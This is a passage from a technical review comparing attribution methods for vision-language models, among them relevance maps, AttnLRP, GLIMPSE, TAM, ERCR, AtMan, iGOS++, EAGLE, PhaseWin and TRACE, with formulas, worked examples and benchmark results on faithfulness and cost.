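The dispute left attention as a clue that needs testing. For current models, the tests suggest that much of the problem is the missing content. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, add it back using the fact that each layer adds its results to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is a sum with identifiable parts. Leaving aside normalization, the part of the score for word y that comes directly from image token p is

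cₚ = Σ α · (W_O W_V hₚ) · w_y,

with the sum running over all heads in all layers. Here α is the attention weight on token p, hₚ is the token's hidden state, the matrices W_V and W_O turn it into the content that the head adds, and w_y is the model's output vector for the word. The map keeps only positive values and needs no backward pass.

Gong and colleagues compared this map with raw attention on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They scaled the log-likelihood of the response so that a blank picture scores 0 and the original scores 100. Deleting the top 30% of pixels lowered the score to 73.5 with raw attention and 50.3 with the new map. Restoring the top 30% to a blank picture raised it to 16.0 with raw attention and 45.2 with the new map. The new map still misses information that reaches the word through other tokens. Gong and colleagues accept that it may be less faithful than gradient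 or perturbation methods, but they wanted a map that needs little enough computation to use during training.

### Relevance maps

Indirect routes are the main concern of Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. Their method keeps a table R with a row and a column for every token. The entry in row i and column j estimates how much of token j has reached token i so far. Before the first layer, no token has drawn on any other, so R starts as the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At each layer, the method does the following:

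1. Take each head's attention matrix A and the gradient ∇A of the target's score with respect to it.
2. Multiply the two entry by entry and set negative products to zero.
3. Average the results over the heads to get a single matrix Ā.
4. Update the table: R ← R + ĀR.

The gradient is used to remove attention that doesn't affect the target. Multiplying Ā by R carries forward the information already mixed into each token, and adding the old R accounts for the skip connection.

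For example, a model with two attention heads might process three tokens: a patch showing the cat, a patch showing leaves, and the word "A". The model predicts "cat" at the position of "A". In the last layer, only the attention row for "A" can affect this prediction, so the gradients for the other rows are zero.

| Row for "A" | Cat patch | Leaf patch | "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
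| Head 1, gradient | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Head 1, positive product | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Head 2, gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head 2, positive product | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average of the products (Ā) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Suppose that in earlier layers the leaf patch drew on the cat patch, so its row in R is (0.5, 1, 0). The cat patch has the row (1, 0, 0) and "A" has (0, 0, 1). The new row for "A" is

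(0, 0, 1) + 0.2 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (0.5, 1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.35, 0.30, 1.10).

The map for "cat" therefore gives the cat patch 0.35 and the leaf patch 0.30. Raw attention, averaged over the two heads, would have given them 0.20 and 0.65. The cat patch scores higher than the leaf patch in the map because some of the information the model took from the leaf patch was originally about the cat.

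Chefer and colleagues tested the method on models that choose an answer or a label. On an image classifier, they removed tokens from the most to the least relevant and then in reverse, measuring the area under the accuracy curve each time. Removing the least relevant tokens first is insertion in reverse, so the difference between the two areas corresponds to the insertion–deletion gap. This difference was 37 percentage points for relevance maps, 22 for the last layer's raw attention, and 33 for attention rollout, an older method that multiplies attention matrices across layers without gradients.

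*LVLM-Interpret* (2024) brought relevance maps to LLaVA in an interactive tool that also displays raw attention and a causal analysis. LLaVA suits the method because its language model handles image and text tokens as one sequence, so a single table R covers both. The relevance scores for a chosen word are in the row for the position that predicts it. Each word needs its own backward pass through all the stored attention matrices, so long answers take minutes to explain. If the method is applied only to the language model, it treats each image token as representing only its own patch, although the image encoder has already mixed information between patches.

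The method has a different problem in models with many layers. The final table is the product (I + Ā_L) … (I + Ā₁), where I is the identity matrix and L is the number of layers. Multiplying out the brackets gives 2ᴸ terms, one for each set of layers through which information could have passed. Since the method has removed all negative values, errors in these terms can add up but can't cancel. Shen found that relevance maps for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which has about 64 layers, had a rank correlation of −0.15 with human attention. Using only the last 12 layers raised the correlation to 0.17. When the method fails this way, the map tends to show a checkerboard of bright patches unrelated to any object.

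### Dividing up the score with AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the target's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, among the inputs. It works backwards from the output, dividing each number's relevance among the numbers that produced it in proportion to their contributions. The total relevance should stay the same from output to input, a property called conservation. Shares can be negative, so LRP can also show evidence against a word, whereas relevance maps discard such evidence.

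Attention makes this harder because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. Suppose a head has weights 0.6 and 0.4 and values 2 and −0.5. Its output is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. If that output has a relevance of 1.0, the first weight and the first value get 0.6 each, and the second weight and the second value get −0.1 each. The four shares add up to 1.0. An older method, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values, so it ignores whatever determined the weights.

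The weights themselves come from a softmax, which turns raw scores x into positive weights s that add up to 1. Raising one score lowers every other weight, so there is no obvious way to divide the relevance. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a linear approximation around the current scores, which gives

Rᵢ = xᵢ (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ),

where R′ᵢ is the relevance of weight i and Rᵢ is the relevance passed back to raw score i. A positive score gets positive relevance only if its weight has more relevance than its size alone would suggest. Conservation isn't exact at this step, because the approximation includes a constant term that takes up the difference.

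AttnLRP is harder to set up than a relevance map. Chefer and colleagues note that their method needs only a few hooks in the attention modules, whereas LRP needs special code for every layer. Li and colleagues had to replace parts of the model and switch off the cache that speeds up text generation. Each target also requires a backward pass, and the memory this uses matters most for long reasoning traces.

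AttnLRP did poorly when its maps were compared with object outlines, but well in removal tests. Li and colleagues measured how well maps matched the outlines of objects in captions from Qwen2-VL-2B. AttnLRP's highlighted area had an average overlap of only 9.9%, compared with 21.2% for a simple activation map. In Gong and colleagues' removal tests, AttnLRP was among the best methods, scoring 52.9 after deletion (lower is better) and 45.7 after insertion (higher is better), compared with 78.3 and 28.0 for the simple activation map. The two studies used different models, so this isn't a strict comparison, but AttnLRP's scattered highlights could easily miss most of an object's outline and still include the patches the model depends on.

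This scatter makes AttnLRP's few highest-ranked patches less trustworthy than the broader set it ranks highly. On OpenPSG, another set of pictures, restoring the top 5% of pixels in its ranking scored −11.8, the worst result of all the methods. The negative score means the response was less likely than with a blank picture. With 30% restored, AttnLRP had the best result, 39.7.

### Combining layers and words in GLIMPSE

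Shen designed GLIMPSE to fix the noise in deep models and to produce one map for a whole answer. It starts, like a relevance map, with the positive products of attention and gradient. It then gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive, and scales each row of the combined matrix E to add up to 1. The layers get weights too:

αₗ ∝ gₗ · exp(0.2 l),

where gₗ is the total size of the gradients in layer l, and the weights add up to 1 over all layers. The exponential makes each layer count 1.22 times as much as the one before. In a 64-layer model, this factor alone puts 91% of the weight on the last 12 layers, although large gradients elsewhere can shift the balance. GLIMPSE is therefore a smoother version of the fix that worked for relevance maps, which was to ignore the early layers. When Shen removed the depth factor, the correlation with human attention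 fell from 0.25 to −0.17, about as bad as an ordinary relevance map.

The update in Shen's paper is R ← R + (I + αₗEₗ)R. This doubles the old table at every layer, which doesn't change the ranking of the patches but halves the influence of each new layer relative to the old table. Because the layer weights add up to 1, routes through two or more layers account for less than a quarter of the relevance that GLIMPSE adds to a row. The map is therefore mostly a weighted average of direct attention in late layers, filtered by gradients. This limits the build-up of noise, but also how much the map can show about indirect routes.

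GLIMPSE combines the maps for individual tokens into one map for the whole answer, weighting each token by its probability multiplied by its average relevance to the prompt. An invented word often has a low probability, so it contributes little to the final map. In one of Shen's examples, a model listed noodles among the dishes in a photograph that had none, and GLIMPSE gave the word a low weight. The map for that word is more useful for investigating such an error, because the map for the whole answer may barely include it. Predictable word endings, such as "ched" in "perched", can get a high weight because they are so probable, even if they hardly depend on the picture.

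Shen's deletion and insertion tests cover the first 5% and 30% of patches. Scores range from 0 for a blurred picture to 1 for the original.

| Map | Deletion, 5% | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 5% | Insertion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.904 | 0.723 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | 0.975 | 0.901 | −0.089 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 | 0.782 | 0.027 | 0.251 |
| Relevance map, all layers | 0.979 | 0.896 | 0.078 | 0.194 |
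| Relevance map, last 12 layers | 0.937 | 0.719 | −0.005 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 | 0.617 | 0.134 | 0.424 |

GLIMPSE leads in every column. Part of the lead may come from how it weights the words in a response, because Shen gave all words equal weight for the other methods and scored the likelihood of the whole response. Without the word weights, GLIMPSE's correlation with human attention drops to 0.18, close to the 0.17 of the 12-layer relevance map. Shen didn't repeat the removal tests without the weights, so it is unclear how much better GLIMPSE explains a single word. It needs the same stored attention matrices as a relevance map and one backward pass per generated token, so memory and compute remain a problem.

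The rollout results also show how little a ranking of methods carries over between models. Rollout did worse than raw attention in Shen's tests but much better in Gong and colleagues' tests, where it scored 58.5 after deletion and 38.4 after insertion. Their model was shallower, with 36 layers, which would fit the explanation that noise builds up with depth. But they also used different pictures and a blank rather than blurred starting point.

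### Activation maps

Other methods use the hidden states of the image tokens instead of attention. The best-known family began with class activation mapping (CAM) for image classifiers. One of its descendants, Grad-CAM, weights each component of the activations at a chosen layer by the gradient of the target's score, then adds up the components at each position. LLaVA-CAM applies this approach to the probabilities of generated tokens, using Smooth Grad-CAM++, a variant that averages over several noisy copies of the input.

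A language model predicts the next word from the final position alone, so the gradient with respect to the image tokens' hidden states after the last layer is exactly zero. LLaVA-CAM therefore has to use an earlier layer, and different layers can give different maps. Its chance-level scores suggest that even a smooth, plausible heatmap may rank the patches no better than a random order.

Li and colleagues avoid gradients altogether. The model's output layer has a vector w for every token in its vocabulary, and it computes a word's logit by multiplying that vector with a hidden state. The same calculation works at an image token:

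Aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w_cat),

where hᵢ is the final hidden state of image token i. Researchers call this kind of reading the logit lens. It works to the extent that the hidden state of a patch showing a cat has come to resemble the output vector for "cat". It needs only the hidden states and the output weights, so it also runs with FlashAttention.

This calculation measures what an image token represents, not whether the model used that information. The final hidden states of the image tokens play no part in predicting the next word, so a patch could score highly for "cat" even if the model wrote the word because of the prompt. Activation maps can still be useful if high-scoring patches are usually the ones the model used, but only removal tests can show whether they are.

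### Subtracting the influence of earlier words

A plain activation map often highlights the objects of earlier words as well. In an example from Li and colleagues, the map for "fork" also covers the plate. They compared pairs of maps from the same captions and found a modest tendency for related words to have similar maps. The correlation between the relatedness of two words and the distance between their maps was −0.16 for random pairs and −0.36 for the most closely related pairs.

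Their method, Token Activation Map (TAM), treats the overlap as interference and removes it:

1. Compute an activation map for the target and for every earlier token in the prompt and the answer.
2. Average the earlier maps into a single interference map E, giving more weight to tokens whose hidden states score highly for the target word. Leave out earlier copies of the target itself.
3. Find the factor s that makes sE as close as possible to the target's map A, and compute A − sE.
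4. Smooth the result with a filter that favours the middle values in each three-by-three block, and set negative values to zero.

The solution to step 3 is the sum of the products AᵢEᵢ divided by the sum of the squares Eᵢ². Suppose the map for "bananas" has values of 8 for the fruit, 6 for the cat and 2 for the background, while the interference map has values of 2, 6 and 2. Then s = 56/44 ≈ 1.27, and the subtraction leaves 5.5 for the fruit and negative values for the rest, so the new map, ignoring the filter, highlights only the fruit.

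The subtraction can also remove the correct region. In the caption about the cat in the banana tree, the map for the earlier word "banana" probably covers the fruit too. Suppose the map for "bananas" is 8, 3 and 2, and the interference map is 8, 2 and 2. Then s ≈ 1.03, the fruit ends up slightly below zero, and only the cat stays positive, at about 0.9. If a map avoids the obvious object and an earlier word refers to the same thing, the subtraction may be the cause, which can be checked by comparing the map with the one before subtraction.

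TAM never changes the input or the model's computation, although Li and colleagues describe the subtraction as causal inference. As a check, they replaced the target word's map with that of a random earlier word, and the overlap with the object's outline fell from 27% to 6%. This shows that the maps are specific to their words, but it doesn't show that the highlighted patches caused the model to write those words.

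Li and colleagues mainly tested TAM for plausibility. On captions from Qwen2-VL-2B, TAM raised the overlap with object outlines from 21.2% to 27.4%. For words such as "the" and "and", where nearly blank maps score well, the score rose from 51.9% to 68.4%. The subtraction alone improved the object score by only 1.2 points, so most of its benefit was on grammatical words. Li and colleagues decided against deletion and insertion tests because masking the picture changes the generated text. Scoring a fixed response avoids this problem, and other researchers have since run such tests on TAM.

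Chen and colleagues tested it and their search method, EAGLE, on caption words that name objects. The table gives the pointing-game score for boxes, the insertion–deletion gap and the time per word.

| Model | TAM, pointing game | TAM, gap | LLaVA-CAM, gap | TAM, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 1.7 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.53 | 0.23 | −0.12 | 4.2 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.06 | 4.9 s |
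| InternVL3.5 4B | 0.58 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 4.6 s |

TAM takes seconds, while EAGLE takes five to seven minutes. TAM's ranking is clearly better than chance on the newer models, but it fails both tests on LLaVA-1.5. Chen and colleagues attribute this to TAM's dependence on the model's activations, which seem to match words to places in the image less well in LLaVA-1.5. The sample is probably small, since all the pointing scores for that model are multiples of 1/77, but TAM's 14 hits out of 77 is still far below its rate on the other models.

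In the outline tests, however, TAM does about equally well on both models. Liang and colleagues report that its average overlap with objects is 27.7% on LLaVA-1.5 7B and 28.1% on Qwen2-VL-7B. A few stray bright patches could ruin a map's pointing-game score without changing the overlap much, but they can't fully explain the negative gap, which uses the whole ranking. The two groups may also have run TAM differently. Until someone resolves this, a reader who wants to use TAM on LLaVA-1.5 should run a removal test on their own pictures first.

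### Averaging over several grids

Liang and colleagues refine TAM in two ways and call the result ERCR. The first change, evidence recomposition, makes the map depend less on the patch grid. An object that spans several patches can produce a fragmented map, and a slightly different grid would fragment it differently. ERCR therefore runs the model on the image at full, three-quarters and half size, and computes an activation map for the same word each time. It then stretches the maps back to the original size and averages them, which reduces the influence of evidence that appears at only one size.

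The second change, context residualization, replaces TAM's way of weighting earlier words. For each earlier position j, ERCR compares the 50 tokens the model considered most likely there with the 50 most likely at the target's position. The similarity rⱼ is close to 1 if the two lists have the same tokens at the top. The map to subtract is

C = Σⱼ (1 − rⱼ) Aⱼ / Σⱼ (1 − rⱼ),

where Aⱼ is the averaged map for the earlier token. ERCR then subtracts βC, with β chosen in the same way as TAM's s, and applies the same filter.

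TAM gives the most weight to earlier words related to the target, while ERCR gives the most weight to unrelated ones. The reasoning behind ERCR is that the maps of related words may contain real evidence for the target, so subtracting them is risky. For "banana" and "bananas", this should keep the fruit in the target's map, at least if the model's likely next words were similar at the two positions.

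On Qwen2-VL-2B, the new weighting alone left the overlap with objects almost unchanged (27.1%, compared with 27.4% for TAM) but raised the score for grammatical words from 68.4% to 91.4%. Averaging over the three image sizes as well raised the overlap to 29.4%. The weighting therefore mainly blanks out maps for words like "the", and the averaging accounts for the better maps of objects.

The subtraction still removes some real evidence. Across 479 object words, Liang and colleagues found that it removed 83% of the averaged map's scores outside the object's outline, but also 58% of those inside. The brightness of an ERCR map is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relied on the picture, although the map may still rank patches well.

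Removal tests support the ranking. When Liang and colleagues deleted the top 10% of pixels on Qwen2-VL-2B, the log-probability of the object word fell by 0.87 for the plain activation map, 0.94 for TAM and 1.21 for ERCR. TAM's subtraction and filter made little difference on that model but a large difference on InternVL2.5-8B, where the drop was 0.12 for the plain map, 1.07 for TAM and 1.24 for ERCR. The results don't include a random ranking of pixels, so they show only how the three methods compare with one another.

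ERCR needs the same access as TAM plus two extra runs of the model on smaller pictures. On an A100 graphics processor, this raised time per caption from 1.61 to 1.93 seconds and memory use from 6.8 to 7.0 gigabytes.

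## Removing parts of the input and searching for the evidence

Removing parts of a picture can produce an attribution map as well as test one. Perturbation methods do this by changing part of the picture and recording how the probability of the original response changes. Most of them need little memory but many runs of the model, and much of the recent research tries to get a good map from fewer runs.

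### Why single regions aren't enough

The simplest experiment is to hide one region, record how far the target's probability falls, put the region back and repeat with the next. A variant is to start from a blank picture and show one region at a time. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 when enough of a cat is visible and 0.1 when it isn't. The table gives the score of each cat region in three photographs.

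| Photograph | Rise when shown alone | Fall when hidden | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats, each filling one region | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| One cat across two regions, both needed | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Two cats, each across two regions that are both needed | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

When two cats each span two of the four regions, hiding one region leaves the other cat intact, and showing only one region never reveals a whole cat. Both experiments therefore give every region a score of zero, although the four regions together raise the probability by 0.8. Real pictures contain similar cases. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that two parts of an object may duplicate each other, and part of the background may matter only in combination with an object.

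Shapley values avoid the zeros by averaging over combinations. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Imagine uncovering the regions one by one in a random order. A region's Shapley value is the average change in probability when its turn comes:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where M is the number of regions, v(S) is the probability with only the regions in S visible, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain region i. The values add up to the difference between the full picture and the blank one. They don't show how the regions work together, though. The first two photographs in the table get identical values, although either region will do in one and both are necessary in the other.

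An exact calculation needs v for all 2ᴹ sets, which means 1,024 pictures for ten regions. *Interpreting vision and language generative models with semantic visual priors* (2023) describes two ways to reduce this for image captions. It builds on Kernel SHAP, which estimates all the Shapley values together by fitting a weighted linear model to the measured outputs. A set with z visible regions has the weight

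(M − 1) / [C(M, z) · z · (M − z)],

where C(M, z) is the number of sets of that size. With ten regions, a set with one visible region has a weight of 0.1 and a set with five has a weight of 0.0014. Kernel SHAP usually samples the sets at random. Taking them in order of weight instead made the errors smaller by orders of magnitude, in tests that used between an eighth and a half of all the sets.

With 64 regions, no realistic budget covers close to an eighth of the possible pictures. A budget of 4,160 would cover only those with one or two regions visible and those with one or two regions hidden. Reducing the number of regions therefore matters more than sampling them well. The paper's other change is to use the model's own image encoder to divide the picture into a chosen number of meaningful regions, so that a few of them can replace a fine grid.

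### Suppressing attention with AtMan

A method can also weaken a token inside the model and leave the pixels alone. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, did this for generative models that were too large for a backward pass on the available hardware. For each image token i, AtMan rescales the raw attention scores in every head and layer, before the model turns them into weights:

H̃ⱼₖ = Hⱼₖ · (1 − f · sᵢₖ).

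Here Hⱼₖ is the raw score from position j to token k, and f is a suppression factor of 0.9. The similarity sᵢₖ is the cosine similarity between the input embeddings of tokens i and k, set to zero below 0.7. Token i has a similarity of 1 with itself, so its scores shrink to 10% of their size, while those of a neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 shrink to 28%. The attribution for token i is the resulting rise in the target's cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of its probability. Computing each token's attribution takes one forward pass.

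Suppressing the neighbours helps with redundancy, because patches of the same fur tend to have similar embeddings, but not with parts that look different and matter only together, such as a face and a body. The multiplication also suppresses a token only where its raw scores are positive, since a raw score of −2 becomes −0.2, which increases the attention to that token. Even so, Deiseroth and colleagues got better maps from this mild suppression than from masking tokens completely.

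The main comparison in the AtMan paper used 27,871 photographs and MAGMA, a vision-language model with 6 billion parameters. It measured how well each method's maps matched the outlines of labelled objects. AtMan had a mean average precision of 65.5%, compared with 60.5% for Integrated Gradients and 58.3% for an earlier method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that combines gradients with relevance propagation. The labelled objects covered 56% of the picture on average, so a random map should score around 56%. Matching outlines tests plausibility, so these scores don't show that AtMan was more faithful.

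AtMan's clearer advantage was its memory use. It needed little more memory than an ordinary forward pass, while the method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf needed more than twice as much and couldn't explain a 34-billion-parameter model within 80 gigabytes. AtMan took one to three seconds of computing time to explain a picture of 144 tokens, about ten times as long as the gradient method. LLaVA-1.5 has four times as many image tokens, so it needs four times as many passes.

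### Optimizing a mask with iGOS++

iGOS++ changes the picture, but it uses gradients to adjust all parts of the mask at once instead of trying out separate removals. It therefore needs backward passes as well as forward ones. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, adapted it to vision-language models.

The mask M has a value between 0 and 1 at every position. Where M is 1, the model receives the original pixel, and where M is 0, it receives a blurred one. The optimization minimizes

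f(M) − f(1 − M) + g(M),

where f is the target's score on the masked picture. A low f(M) means that blurring the selected area destroys the evidence, and a high f(1 − M) means that the selected area is sufficient alone. The term g penalizes areas that are large or ragged. The finished heatmap is 1 − M.

The original iGOS++ optimized one mask for deletion and another for insertion, then multiplied them. These masks were hard to optimize for vision-language models, whose answers often depend on several parts of an image, so Xing and colleagues use a single mask for both. They also add a penalty to g that fades during optimization. The penalty makes the problem easier at the start, so the mask is less likely to get stuck at a poor solution.

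An open-ended answer has no single score to optimize, so the method constructs one from the tokens that depend on the picture. It computes each token's log-probability with the original picture and with a fully blurred one, keeps the tokens whose log-probability falls by more than a set amount when the picture is blurred, and adds up their log-probabilities. In an answer that names Leonardo da Vinci as the painter, blurring barely changes the log-probabilities of later pieces of the name, such as "ardo" and "inci", so the method excludes them. It also always excludes the first token of the answer, because that token mostly determines how the sentence is built.

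Two other changes let the method work with newer designs. For models with several image encoders, the same mask covers the picture before any encoder processes it. For models that split a picture into crops, Xing and colleagues rewrote the cropping step because gradients couldn't pass through the standard image-processing code.

Published results for iGOS++ differ sharply. For LLaVA-1.5 on the MMVP questions, Xing and colleagues report an insertion area of 0.811 and a deletion area of 0.366. Chen and colleagues report 0.772 and 0.770 for the same method, model and benchmark, which is no better than a random ranking. Xing and colleagues tested a filtered set of questions and may have scored only the tokens they had selected. But the choice of tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between the two areas is only 0.004 even on the tokens that Chen and colleagues classify as sensitive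 to the image. The optimized mask may also suit blurring better than other kinds of removal. Anyone planning to rely on iGOS++ should test it with the filling, model and targets they will use.

### EAGLE's greedy search

EAGLE builds its ranking one region at a time, using forward passes alone:

1. Divide the picture into about 64 superpixels with SLICO, a standard segmentation algorithm.
2. Keep the response fixed and choose the target tokens, which can be a word, a phrase or the whole response.
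3. Add each remaining region in turn to the set S of regions chosen so far, and compute F(S) = Σ p(yₜ | S) + Σ [1 − p(yₜ | V \ S)].
4. Keep the region that gives the highest F, and repeat until every region has a place in the ranking.

V is the set of all regions, V \ S is the picture with S hidden, and both sums run over the target tokens. The first sum measures sufficiency and the second measures necessity.

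For a single target token, a region's gain in the first round is how much the token's probability rises when only that region is shown, plus how much it falls when that region is hidden. This gain is 0.8 for each cat region in the first two example photographs, so EAGLE finds the evidence in both. When a photograph has two cats that each fill one region, EAGLE also finds the second cat. Once the first cat is in S, showing the second adds nothing, but hiding both lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so the necessity term puts the second cat next. In the photograph with two cats across four regions, every region's gain is still zero in the first round, so EAGLE's first choice depends on small accidental differences between regions.

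The colours of an EAGLE map need more caution than its ranking. The algorithm sets each region's brightness to that of the region ranked just above it, minus the change in F caused by adding the lower-ranked region. If the second region adds 0.5 and the third adds 0.01, the second is 0.5 darker than the first, but the third is only 0.01 darker than the second. The second and third regions therefore look almost equally important, although the second contributed fifty times as much. The same ranking also provides an influence score, which estimates how far each token depended on the picture rather than on the earlier words.

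For 64 regions, Chen and colleagues' formula gives 2,080 forward passes, one for each candidate. But the objective uses two pictures for each candidate, one with only S visible and one with S hidden, so the search takes 4,160 forward passes. Gu, Wang and colleagues counted an average of 4,148 when they ran a greedy search of this kind on Qwen2.5-VL 3B.

On captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, EAGLE had an insertion area of 0.70, compared with 0.56 for iGOS++. EAGLE used 17.7 gigabytes of memory and took 436 seconds per caption, while iGOS++ used 96.9 gigabytes and took 63 seconds. EAGLE's lead in insertion is partly due to its optimizing what the test measures. The lead was smaller when the same model answered MMVP questions, at 0.78 compared with 0.74. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the answers depending more on reasoning and language priors.

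The easiest way to speed up the search is to use fewer regions. With 36 regions instead of 64, the number of passes falls by two-thirds, to 1,332. When Chen and colleagues tested this on the same model, the insertion area fell only from 0.701 to 0.687, and the deletion area stayed at 0.46. The map is coarser, and the scores aren't strictly comparable because they tested each version on its own regions. Still, there is no reason in these results to think a quick first look needs 64 regions.

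### Fewer passes with PhaseWin

After every choice, EAGLE rescores all the remaining regions, including those that have never made much difference. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, skip most of this work by dividing the search into phases:

1. Score every remaining region once and accept the best one as the anchor.
2. Compare the other regions' gains with the anchor's. Regions with a similar gain go into a pool, regions with almost none drop out of the search, and the rest wait for the next phase.
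3. Take the 16 leading regions in the pool and rescore only the most promising of them, accepting or postponing each one. Refill the group from the pool as regions leave it.
4. When a new gain falls well below the gains accepted so far, end the phase and scan all the waiting regions again.

They tested this on 275 photographs with captions from two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. For comparison, they included RISE, an older attribution method that shows the model thousands of randomly masked copies of a picture and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that keep the target likely.

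| Method | 3B, insertion | 3B, deletion | 3B, passes | 7B, insertion | 7B, deletion | 7B, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.561 | 0.509 | 5,000 | 0.554 | 0.502 | 5,000 |
| Greedy search | 0.641 | 0.437 | 4,169 | 0.628 | 0.435 | 2,932 |
| PhaseWin | 0.635 | 0.452 | 1,413 | 0.616 | 0.447 | 1,402 |

PhaseWin needs half as many passes as the greedy search on the larger model and a third as many on the smaller one. The greedy search needed fewer passes on the larger model because the researchers used a different segmentation algorithm, which produced fewer regions (about 54, judging by the number of passes). PhaseWin needed about 1,400 passes on both models. Gu, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of passes it needs depends much more on how many distinct pieces of evidence the model uses than on how finely the picture is divided. Two models are weak evidence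 for that, and the savings vary. On Florence-2, a vision-language model they tested on finding objects, PhaseWin only reduced the passes from 2,548 to 2,184.

The shortcut reduces faithfulness somewhat. On the 7B model, the gap between insertion and deletion falls from 0.193 to 0.169, or about 13%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, going from 64 to 36 regions reduced the gap by only about 5% and saved more passes. The comparison is rough because the captions and targets were different, but it suggests trying fewer regions first and keeping PhaseWin for maps that need fine detail.

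Gu, Zhang and colleagues also correct a common justification for greedy search. If a score never falls as regions are added and has diminishing returns, meaning that a region never adds more to a large set than to a smaller one inside it, a greedy search is certain to reach at least 63% of the best possible score. Mathematicians call such a function submodular. Earlier work on attribution relied on this result by analogy, but EAGLE's objective can't have diminishing returns except in a trivial case. For a single target token,

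F(S) + F(V \ S) = 2

for every set S, since the four probabilities cancel. It follows that a region adds exactly as much when it comes last as when it comes first. If its contribution can only shrink along the way but has to end where it started, it can never change at all. The regions would then have to contribute independently, which makes any search unnecessary.

They offer a different guarantee, which assumes that the evidence forms a few blocks and that the first region chosen from a block provides most of that block's contribution. This assumption holds when the model can recognize a cat from any one of several patches, but not when it needs the face and body together.

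### Searching for a fixed number of regions

Many users don't need all 64 regions in order. They want to know which ten, say, were enough for the answer. Gu, Wang and colleagues search for such a set directly with a method called TRACE, which can find combinations that have no useful first step:

1. Fix the number of regions k and give every region the same starting score.
2. Add random noise to the scores and keep the k highest regions as a mask. Repeat this to get 32 masks.
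3. Show the model only the regions in each mask, and record the probability of the answer's first token.
4. Take the best seven masks and count how often each region occurs in them. Raise the scores of frequent regions and lower those of rare ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been five rounds, then return the best mask found in any of them.

The search uses at most 160 passes to test masks, although there are about 151 billion ways to choose ten regions from 64. It can still succeed because many masks are nearly as good as the best one. If one random mask in 200 reached at least 80% of the best possible score, 160 random masks would include one of them 55% of the time. If each round also raised the odds of drawing such a mask by half, the chance would be 88%. Gu, Wang and colleagues assumed both the one-in-200 rate and the improvement per round rather than measuring them.

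TRACE can also provide the start of a full ranking. It orders the regions in the mask and keeps just enough of them to reach 80% of the mask's score. A greedy search or PhaseWin then ranks the rest. CoPAIR, from the same paper, finds a starting set without random sampling. It merges 64 regions into 16 larger groups, scores each group, and then scores all pairs among the best 14. Scoring pairs can reveal evidence split between two groups, but a large group may include background that the answer doesn't depend on.

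The table gives results on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Deletion areas are for the Qwen model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, insertion | Deletion | Passes | LLaVA-1.5 7B, insertion | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGOS++ | 0.775 | 0.754 | – | 0.788 | – |
| Greedy search | 0.931 | 0.371 | 4,148 | 0.915 | 4,255 |
| PhaseWin | 0.925 | 0.416 | 2,239 | 0.909 | 1,543 |
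| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.930 | 0.421 | 2,098 | 0.910 | 1,434 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.935 | 0.369 | 4,094 | 0.916 | 4,218 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.935 | 0.367 | 3,984 | 0.917 | 4,102 |
| TRACE alone | 0.891 | 0.685 | 164 | 0.886 | 164 |

Starting the greedy search from TRACE makes little difference, raising its insertion area by less than 0.005 on the Qwen model and saving about 4% of the passes. TRACE alone gets most of the greedy search's insertion score with 4% of the passes, but its deletion area is poor because it scores masks only by whether they are sufficient. If a picture has two cats, it can stop at one, and hiding that cat then changes little. A TRACE mask is therefore good evidence that certain regions are enough for an answer, but weak evidence that the answer depended on them. Gu, Wang and colleagues also use these masks to correct wrong answers on RePOPE, a revised version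 of POPE.

The mask isn't unique either. In tests on an image classifier, the researchers compared the top eight regions from a search for ten with those from a search for eight, and only 46% were the same. Several different sets may be about equally sufficient, so a region's absence from the mask doesn't mean that the model ignored it.

### How much of the memory gap is engineering

Gradient methods may not need a far larger graphics processor, even though iGOS++ used 96.9 gigabytes and EAGLE used 17.7. Gu, Wang and colleagues show that careful programming can remove most of this difference. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, they reduced the peak memory of iGOS++ from 93.9 to 18.9 gigabytes, compared with 13.4 for TRACE. On Qwen2.5-VL 3B, they reduced it from 35.2 to 18.4, compared with 7.2 for TRACE.

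They used several standard techniques on LLaVA-1.5:

- They froze the model's weights, so that the backward pass computed no gradients for them.
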